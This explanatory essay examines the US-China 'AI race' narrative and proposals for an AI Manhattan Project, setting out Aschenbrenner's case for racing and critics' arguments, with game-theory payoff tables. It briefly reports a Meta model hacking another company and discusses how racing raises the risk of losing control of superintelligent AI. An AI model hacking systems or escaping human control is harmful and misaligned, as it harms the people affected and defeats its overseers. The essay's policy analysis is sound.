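# Countering the idea of an AI arms race: whether to do it, and how

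## What the race narrative says and how it took hold

The AI race narrative is the claim that states or companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence first, and that losing would be disastrous. The competitors are usually said to be the United States and China. The narrative often appears alongside the Manhattan Project proposal, the claim that a government should fund and direct a crash programme to build advanced AI, as the United States did for the atomic bomb. Both ideas have spread widely among American officials and technology executives since 2017. Supporters think they are true and want people in power to act on them. Opponents think they are false, or dangerous even where partly true, but disagree about whether to argue back or to stop repeating them.

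Official U.S. documents state both that the country is in an AI race and that it must win. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and adds that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." Eight months earlier, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence.

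### The vocabulary

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for an idea that spreads from person to person. People who call the race narrative a meme use the word in that sense, which doesn't imply that the idea is true or false. Sound advice can be a meme too, such as "boil the water before you drink it." Another meme is the call for "a Manhattan Project for" almost anything. Samuel Hammond, who made one such proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), concedes that the phrase is a cliché of American politics and "seldom merits the hype."

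A narrative strings events into a story with characters and a direction. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. The phrase made a product launch part of a contest between superpowers. Framing is a smaller matter of wording that makes some features of an issue stand out and others recede. For example, in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how people in the United States and China talked about the Nvidia chips behind R1, which Nvidia had built to reduced specifications so that it could sell them in China under American export rules. American officials described a chokepoint with a leak in it, Chinese state media described a blockade that had failed, and Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price.

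Competition means only that rivals want something they cannot all have, and it can go on indefinitely, as it has among carmakers for more than a century. A race has a finish and a winner, like the race to put a person on the Moon. In an arms race, rivals build up military power in response to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear warheads. Headline writers use these terms interchangeably, but scholars are more careful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI has uses across the economy and is not a particular weapon. They accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI.

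Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single AGI system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a clinical trial. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Since September 2026, however, the White House has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so in an official American text from that autumn the word may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

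A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state might have one if its AI could find and destroy every enemy missile submarine before any of them fired. Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite worry about this prospect, while others think countermeasures would prevent it. Much of the race narrative's urgency depends on this concept, because a country whose rival gained such an advantage could lose its independence, not just money as in an ordinary technology market.

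A self-fulfilling prophecy is an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The textbook example is a bank run, in which depositors wrongly think that a sound bank will fail, all withdraw their money at once, and so cause it to fail. Critics fear that a mistaken belief in an AI race could start one in the same way.

### China's plan and the American answer, 2017 to 2022

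On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Under the plan, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, and some of its technology was to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition" in which China should seek a "first-mover advantage", and justified this strategy partly on the grounds that the major developed countries had already made AI a national strategy. It also listed China's weaknesses in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and gave a good deal of space to hospitals, pensions and factories. The text supports reading the plan either as a bid for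 supremacy or as a large industrial policy.

Washington mostly took the first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 critical history of the narrative, identifies this plan as the start of American fear of losing an AI race. *Wired* ran a headline about a "new global arms race" in AI nineteen days after the plan's release, and the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg used the same phrase the next year. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the contest equal to or above the space race.

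The 2017 date is a slight simplification, though. Researchers at CSET, a centre for technology and security policy at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. They found that the number of articles describing AI as a competition grew over the period, but that their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. The count included rivalry between companies and covered only three outlets, so it does not overturn Transformer's account. More likely, journalists were already writing about AI as a contest, and the plan supplied a named opponent.

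Meanwhile, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a group of fifteen technologists, executives, academics and security officials led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. It issued its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021 (The War Zone, *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI*, 2021). In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that it "must win the AI competition" with China. They asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion more for chip factories. They took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, in effect treating its 2030 target, or roughly that, as a threat.

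Their letter is milder than much of what followed. One passage is about racing "together with partners" towards things like vaccines. The letter never mentions AGI, and the closest thing it has to a finish line is "the AI era".

The idea that the race had a finish line came later. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and the next month OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Transformer, three beliefs then became popular in American policy circles: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would hold a decisive strategic advantage. Together these beliefs turn a competition into a race, because they give it a nearby finish line and a prize that nobody can share. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case to a wide readership in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness".

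### The race as official language, 2024 to 2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China, called for an AGI programme in a report published on 19 November 2024. The programme came first among the report's ten key recommendations, out of 32 in total. All twelve members voted to approve the report, but it also covered subjects such as consumer imports and Taiwan, so the vote is weak evidence of how strongly each member felt about AGI.

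The recommendation contains only two specific measures. Congress would give the executive branch money and multi-year contracting authority to pay leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defence would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority grade in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The government would thus fund private firms and be their priority customer. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, noted for Reuters that the commissioners offered no specific investment strategies.

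The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also defined its goal oddly. It described AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half describes AGI as most people use the term and the second comes closer to superintelligence, so it was unclear which one Congress was being asked to fund. On the day of publication, The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, objected that the commissioners were calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Their proposal still suited the political mood. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China.

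The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". It compared the contest to the space race and called itself a "roadmap to victory", but its idea of victory differs from the Commission's. The plan says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. It proposes lighter regulation, more data centres and power plants, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter enforcement of chip controls. Transformer connects this idea of victory to doubts inside the administration about whether AGI was near. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, described winning as a world that runs on American technology. A contest over whose technology the world uses has no obvious end and need not produce a decisive strategic advantage, so "race" in this sense is close to a strong word for competition. But the plan also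 says that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", so the older meaning survives alongside the newer one.

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, combined the two ideas. Its first paragraph says America is in "a race for global technology dominance" and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

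By late 2026, officials were talking about an AI race more bluntly, even as diplomacy between the US and China became friendlier. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump, from a *New York Times* report of 14 September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan leaves unclear what winning would mean. Liu and Widder write that in mid-November Trump and Xi Jinping were about to meet in Shenzhen, where observers expected them to continue a dialogue on AI.

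### Three things called a Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the United States Army, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. It tested one in July 1945, less than seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan the following month.

People who invoke the Manhattan Project for AI have different aims. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, had already noticed that some of those asking about such a project wanted to advance the technology, while others wanted to keep it within guardrails. The Commission's proposal for a crash programme for AGI belongs with the first group.

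Hammond's proposal, from May 2023, focused on AI safety. He wanted the government to compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety research. Work on existing models could continue as before, somewhat more powerful models would need outside audits, and the riskiest training runs could happen only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks. Outside scientists would be able to study large models, and the government would gain its own computing power. One purpose was to "forestall the present arms-race dynamic".

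Hammond wanted his safety project to use public money to build models far more powerful than any company could yet justify commercially, including ones that might be dangerous, so that researchers could see the dangers early. He chose the analogy because the Manhattan Project set out to master atomic weapons, not to slow their development. He estimated that the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, while training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost at most $200 million. A critic who fears fast progress could object to his safety project on nearly the same grounds as to the Commission's.

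The Genesis Mission is a science programme. Trump's order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that joins its supercomputers to federal scientific datasets, trains AI models on them, and uses AI agents to test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least twenty problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one. The order does not mention AGI and sets no budget, making the work "subject to available appropriations". The mission borrows mainly the name, the department's ancestry and the sense of urgency from the original project.

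So an argument against "a Manhattan Project for AI" can easily address the wrong claim. People can also believe in the race without supporting the project. Schmidt, who had urged Congress in 2021 to win the race, was arguing against a Manhattan Project for AGI by March 2025, according to a headline in press coverage collected by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Hammond, by contrast, wanted a project partly to calm the race.

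### Countering an idea and suppressing it

Countering an idea, also called counter-speech, means answering it openly with argument, evidence or a rival account. The newsletter's same-day attack on the Commission is an example. Suppressing an idea means reducing its spread without answering it. A researcher who leaves a line out of a talk, an editor who turns down an essay and a state that bans a book all do this, though few people would judge the three alike.

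Which response makes sense depends partly on what one thinks is wrong with the idea. Someone who believes the race narrative is false can rebut it, but doing so means repeating it. Someone who suspects that it is true, but that spreading it will cause harm, has no honest rebuttal to offer and may prefer silence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of risk, which arises from spreading information, even true information, an information hazard.

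People take four main positions on the race narrative. Those who want to win the race accept the narrative and want governments to act on it. Others want to contest it in public as false or harmful. A third group would keep the idea quiet, because even criticism can spread it to people who had not thought of it. A fourth would leave the narrative alone and steer the competition, because they think rivalry will continue whatever people call it and that its rules and direction matter more.

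## The case that the race is real and must be won

Supporters of racing seldom write out their argument in full. Leopold Aschenbrenner came closest in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it decisive military and economic power.
2. A rival will build it regardless of what one's own country does.
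3. The rival's lead would be worse than one's own.
4. One's own country can hold a lead and use it well.
5. So the state should mobilise to get there first.

### Aschenbrenner's version

To support the first premise, Aschenbrenner cited the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to prepare its defenses. The coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks. Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as sensors, guided weapons and early stealth. With superintelligence, he argued, a lead of one to three years could matter as much, because billions of automated scientists would do a century of military research in under a decade. He thought that even nuclear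 weapons would not save the loser, because the leader could hunt down its submarines and send swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage its missiles before launch.

Aschenbrenner did not think China was making an all-out attempt at AGI in 2024. His second premise was that it would do so once the Communist Party saw what was at stake, and that it could then catch up by building faster and by stealing. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, though these delivered perhaps a half or a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. In ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American labs had better algorithms, but he expected China to steal them because he considered the labs' security so weak.

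On the third premise, he feared a dictatorship that nothing could end, because robot soldiers and police would obey one leader perfectly and coups and uprisings would no longer be a threat. He admitted that he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions. He also said he didn't know what the right values were and wanted to preserve societies that could notice and correct their mistakes, so his argument did not rely only on American values being better.

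The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, because Aschenbrenner also thought that superintelligence could escape control or spread new weapons of mass destruction. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safe, which he called "cashing in" part of the lead, but a country only two months ahead could not. He doubted that a treaty could provide that time instead. During the Cold War each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that broke a treaty with a secret crash programme would have gained very little. If a few months' lead in AI decides everything, a country that cheated in the same way could win outright. His plan was to get clearly ahead and only then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on proliferation.

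*Situational Awareness* calls for the labs to mobilise by locking down their secrets, building their largest computing clusters in America and working with the military and intelligence agencies. A later part treats a government AGI project as inevitable and expects the US government to recognise the need for one in about 2027.

### Officials and executives accept parts of it

Other prominent advocates hold some of these premises and drop or contradict the rest. President Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" is more or less the first premise. On 13 September 2026, Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reported his response to calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for a slower pace. He said that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating the risks and that America had to keep its edge over Beijing. He also said that Xi Jinping "wants to get along",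 which seems inconsistent with the view that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe. His administration has also let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

Vice President JD Vance raised the second premise with the *New York Times* in May 2025. He worried that China might not stop if America paused, and that Americans could end up subject to Chinese-run AI. Eric Schmidt was more certain: *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a summary of his views, quotes the claim that other nations "will undoubtedly strive to be the first" to reach AGI.

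Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, describes a different race, one to adopt military AI quickly. In his AI strategy for the Department of War, dated 9 January 2026, he ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. He told senior staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment meaning making AI systems do what their designers intend. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he classed obstacles in testing and evaluation as operational risks. But his strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. He expects military AI to remain a race "for the foreseeable future", with no finish line, and he prefers competition among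 small teams to central planning, which is close to the opposite of a Manhattan Project.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants the United States to stay ahead in AI but doesn't want the winner to keep superintelligence to itself. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and warned that delaying American releases by a month could let foreign models race ahead. He supported export controls on chips and wrote that falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger security problem than any particular harm from developing AI. A Meta model had hacked another company days earlier, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. But he also thought that nobody, including any American company or government, should have a monopoly on superintelligence.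 He wanted billions of people to have their own, partly through open models that anyone can copy.

That is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. Zuckerberg observed that rivals absorb innovations within months, and he defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A country that followed his advice might sell the world's most popular AI, but it would struggle to keep the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work. Zuckerberg would reply that safety comes from many competing systems checking each other. If he is right, the reasons to be first are mainly commercial and political, and they are much weaker than the fear of conquest.

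### Why they want people to hear it

Race advocates repeat the narrative partly to prevent complacency. Aschenbrenner thought many Americans had written China off after the 2022 chip controls, and he compared this to writing off Google when ChatGPT came out. Google took a year and a half to become a serious competitor again. On this view, a country that believes it has no rival will leave its secrets unguarded until it is too late.

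Warnings can also bring in money and security. Protecting a lab against a foreign intelligence service is expensive and slows research, so a company has little reason to do it unless its competitors and its government also take the threat seriously. The results so far are mixed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog's review of his predictions, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and noted that export controls were loosened, contrary to the security response he expected. He also has a financial interest in being right about AI's growth. According to Aalborg University, he founded an AI investment fund, now managing over $1.5 billion, after OpenAI fired him in April 2024. His arguments still need to be answered on their merits.

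The remaining reason is deterrence. *What Does Winning Look Like?*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, imagines a world where constant innovation offsets adversaries' military spending and discourages them from aggression. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China also depends on Beijing knowing that it will lose, so America has to make its lead visible.

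A warning meant for Congress can also reach Beijing. Aschenbrenner expected China to mobilise as a consensus formed that AGI was near, so the more people he convinced, the sooner China's effort might begin. His best answer is that trillion-dollar data centres would alert China anyway. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, makes the sharper objection that his story of national danger helps create the world it describes.

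People who hold this position think the harmful meme is the claim that there is no race, or that America can safely slow down. On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. RedState's *Trump* (2026), a sympathetic report, compared the alleged conspiracy to earlier occasions when, in its author's view, China had spread panic among Americans. But it ended by asking whether AI's critics were serving a propaganda effort or had a point. Days before Trump's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Beijing may well enjoy such statements, but that doesn't affect whether Hubinger is right.

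### Would a lead be decisive?

The Gulf War may make the first premise look more secure than it is. The coalition won with weapons it had already built and shipped to the desert, against a country without nuclear arms. A country that leads in AI research would still have to turn that lead into weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. Robotics is also progressing slowly, so it might take years before factories could build even a brilliant drone design in large numbers.

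They also question how big a lead would have to be. Race advocates tend to imagine some capability level at which the leader can dominate everyone below it, including a rival one level behind. But the leader might instead need to be at level 30 while the rival is still at 15. A gap that wide is hard to open if catching up is easier than pushing forward, and harder still if rivals can steal the model. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five would stop top-priority attacks by the best-resourced states.

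An advocate's best reply is that there could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on. A gap of fifteen levels might then take months. Policy can also address theft, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the labs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an explosion could happen, but answer that the faster it goes, the more likely people are to lose control of the result. A country dominated by its own AI would have no strategic advantage.

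The first premise is therefore possible but far from established. Dismissing it for that reason would be a mistake, since a moderate chance of foreign domination is worth a lot of effort to avoid. But the same uncertainty should make an advocate less willing to accept large risks to win.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

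The first danger is war. If an American superintelligence would neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China has reason to stop the project before it is finished, perhaps by cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then America has no need to race. America might hide its progress, but a project of this size uses too much electricity and too many people and chips to stay secret. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, which implies a close race with none of the spare time that America was supposed to use for safety. Spies who get in would let the rival keep pace, but keeping them out gives the rival more reason to attack.

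Race advocates can draw a good reply from their critics Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that a preventive war is likely. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. A government worried enough to spend billions on AI could easily still be unwilling to risk losing its cities.

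That reply works best early in the race. Near the end the stakes rise, and Rendall and colleagues think visible signs of an intelligence explosion could make a state accept the kind of risk the United States ran in the Cuban missile crisis. Aschenbrenner's plan is most vulnerable at this point, because he wanted China to know it was about to lose so that it would negotiate. A nuclear-armed government that learns this could instead attack while it still can. He saw the problem and hoped a generous offer would prevent what he called "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. The offer would have to come early, and China would have to believe that the United States would keep its word once nobody could force it to.

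The premise also raises the stakes of Katzke and Futerman's second danger, loss of control. A system able to beat every army on Earth would be especially dangerous to lose control of. It would probably also have improved very fast, because otherwise rivals would have had time to match it, and that speed would leave little time to develop controls. Advocates answer that the leader can pause. It can, but only if it is willing to. Hegseth told his department to worry more about slowness than about imperfect alignment, and Zuckerberg opposed most delays of even a month. Neither man runs the whole American effort, but they don't sound like people planning to use a lead to pause.

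The third danger is that whoever controls the winning system, whether a company, a project director or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese or Russian dominance so long as the United States stayed a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would, especially after a project run quickly and in secret. An advocate can fairly reply that American dominance would still be preferable, since America would at least start with elections and independent courts. This reply supports a weaker version of the third premise, that an American victory would make tyranny less likely but would not rule it out.

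### Whether restraint can work

Both sides use game theory to describe the choice of whether to race. Race advocates usually picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries do better if both hold back than if both race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman prefer a trust dilemma, in which each country most wants mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff of a mutual race because of the risks, and the payoff of racing alone because a lead may not be decisive. The table gives one country's payoffs. Only the order within each column means much, and the columns use different scales.

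| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Revised version | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The disagreement is mostly about the first two rows. A country is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would rather win alone than have nobody build superintelligence, and in a trust dilemma if it considers winning too dangerous.

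In the trust dilemma, holding back can be the better choice even for a side that isn't certain its rival will do the same. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspectors need not be perfect, and that satellites could spot the enormous data centres such a project needs. But the threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If that value is 3 instead of 10, *p* has to exceed one half.

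Inspection may also get harder. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would suffer if developers learned to train a superintelligence on scattered or much smaller machines, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms to eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. An advocate can also use Katzke and Futerman's own example, in which America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that puts its own survival first will build it. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that the world is playing Russian roulette when several powers each accept such a gamble.

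The revised payoffs in the middle column support the case for racing more than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum seem to intend. They point out that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a country does equally well either way if its rival holds back. But if the rival races, a country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so under these payoffs racing is still the better choice whenever there is any doubt about what the rival will do.

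Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main answer is that the table wrongly treats the rival's choice as fixed. An American race would persuade China that it has to race too, while agreements, inspections and penalties could make restraint more attractive. They add in a footnote that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, in which case a mutual race could deserve a score below 0. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, because they consider that unrealistic. The second premise matters most here, and advocates tend to assume it without much argument.

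### Safety research during a race

Advocates also argue that racing helps safety. They say researchers learn most about controlling powerful AI by studying it, and strong systems can do some of the research themselves, so slowing down would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument seriously but think it is incomplete. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them.

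Solving alignment would deal directly with the danger of takeover by misaligned AI, but other routes to catastrophe would remain: deliberate misuse, preventive war, a build-up of shocks that breaks social systems, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Those need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to develop however capable the models are. An advocate of winning the race could argue that a leading country would be best placed to build those institutions. That is probably true, but the country would still need enough time to build them.

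Rendall and colleagues bring these worries together as a "triple risk": America could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI. A country that starts a race may speed up a rival that goes on to win. They also describe how war could start from misjudgment as well as from a deliberate strike on data centres. Governments can't count AI capability as easily as missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis believing that they were stronger.

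Advocates of racing answer the first risk by saying that if China is going to race, staying out is the surest way to lose. They might also argue that a large, obvious lead makes war through miscalculation less likely than a close contest does. That is plausible once the lead is established, but less so during the years spent gaining it.

On the third risk, the two sides could agree that even competing states should share what they learn about alignment. Rendall and colleagues favour this because no country gains from a rival losing control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner could support such sharing without giving up any of his premises, though he would still want to stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues would still object to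 that aim, largely because they see little sign that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence.

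## The case for contesting the narrative in public

Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue mainly against racing. Other critics also object to the talk about a race and want people to challenge it openly. Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, made an early version of this case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They wrote it in November 2017, four months after China published its AI plan, and separated three sources of harm: race rhetoric on its own, an actual race, and somebody winning.

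Arms race rhetoric can do damage even if it doesn't speed up AI development, because it makes some proposals harder to voice. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington the following spring, conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials" when he called for international cooperation alongside two Chinese scientists. These are only anecdotes, and there is no way to count how many proposals people have held back.

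An actual race brings pressure to cut corners on safety and governance, and raises the risk of conflict. Believing that there is a race may have the same effects. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the perception of a race could prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems, and that this was a greater danger to countries than falling behind.

The harm that could come from winning the race is the easiest to overlook, because race advocates treat winning as the good outcome. Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad* grants for the sake of argument that Chinese dominance would be distinctively worrying, then asks why American dominance wouldn't also be worrying, in a different way. Critics with this concern would object even to a quick, peaceful, careful race, which critics who cared only about accidents and war would not.

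Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted AI researchers to help counter these risks, partly by describing the rush to build powerful AI in terms that encourage collaboration and responsible progress. Researchers had some leverage because companies were competing for a small pool of them. They probably have less influence over the language of an arms race now that presidents and senators use it.

### What *The Most Dangerous Fiction* calls fiction

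Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, circulated as a manuscript in May 2025 and published as a book chapter in 2026. The fiction is that the United States and China are racing to AGI, with a decisive strategic advantage for whoever arrives first. A race needs at least two competitors, and he thinks the real race to AGI is among American companies. The story of a race between countries comes mostly from the West. According to the summary of his argument in MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, China publicly puts more weight on modernising its economy, and its formal statements on military AI call for governance to prevent an arms race.

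He calls it plausible that AI will at some point reach a phase in which it speeds up AI research and the leader can hold or widen its lead indefinitely. Both are among the assumptions he attributes to the strong version of the race story, in an account quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). So he agrees with Aschenbrenner on much of what might happen, but disagrees about whether two governments are already racing towards it.

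This concession helps explain why he thinks the fiction is dangerous. If a lasting lead is possible, a government that believes the story has a reason to take enormous risks, whereas if no such lead were possible, it would only waste money and perhaps neglect safety. "The world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction," Ó hÉigeartaigh writes. He fears that the narrative will legitimise cutting corners on safety, speed up military adoption and eventually become self-fulfilling.

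*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how the arms race narrative might influence Beijing. If Chinese leaders accept that second place means permanent subjugation, their two sensible responses are to catch up or to stop everyone. Catching up could include stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Stopping everyone could mean disrupting the production of advanced chips, which Werner feared could lead to an attack on Taiwan. The "missile gap" of the 1950s, which Haydn Belfield has used as a warning to people in AI, is one precedent for racing against a rival who was far behind.

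The word "fiction" may not stay accurate, though. If the prophecy fulfils itself, the race will be real, and critics will have to argue instead that racing is a bad idea even when the other side is doing it.

### People can race when it doesn't pay

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, makes the simplest form of that argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She compares three games in which two players each decide whether to build a weapon or pass. Building costs one unit. In the ordinary arms race, a player who builds when the other doesn't takes all ten of the other's units. In the "suicide race", everyone loses everything if anyone builds. In the middle version, there is a 50% chance of this if anyone builds, and otherwise the payoffs are the same as in the ordinary arms race. The table gives one player's average payoff.

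| Outcome for one player | Arms race (no risk of doom) | 50% risk of doom | Suicide race (certain doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| It passes alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Best choice | Always build | Copy the other player | Always pass |

The −1 in the middle column is the cost of building, since the 50% chance of losing ten and the 50% chance of gaining ten cancel out. That column ranks the outcomes in the same order as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Grace adds that the level of risk determines which game the players are in.

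Her rules also determine how high the chance of doom, *p*, must be before the best move changes. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it beats passing only while *p* is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, passing is worth −10 and building is worth −1 − 10*p*, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys Grace cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, far below both thresholds, so on these payoffs the game is still an arms race.

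Grace says she made up the numbers, and that human extinction isn't really ten times as bad as paying for the research. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. But the 90% threshold doesn't change, because in her game a second builder doesn't make extinction more likely. The simple model is therefore a good argument against starting a race but a poor one against joining a race a rival has started.

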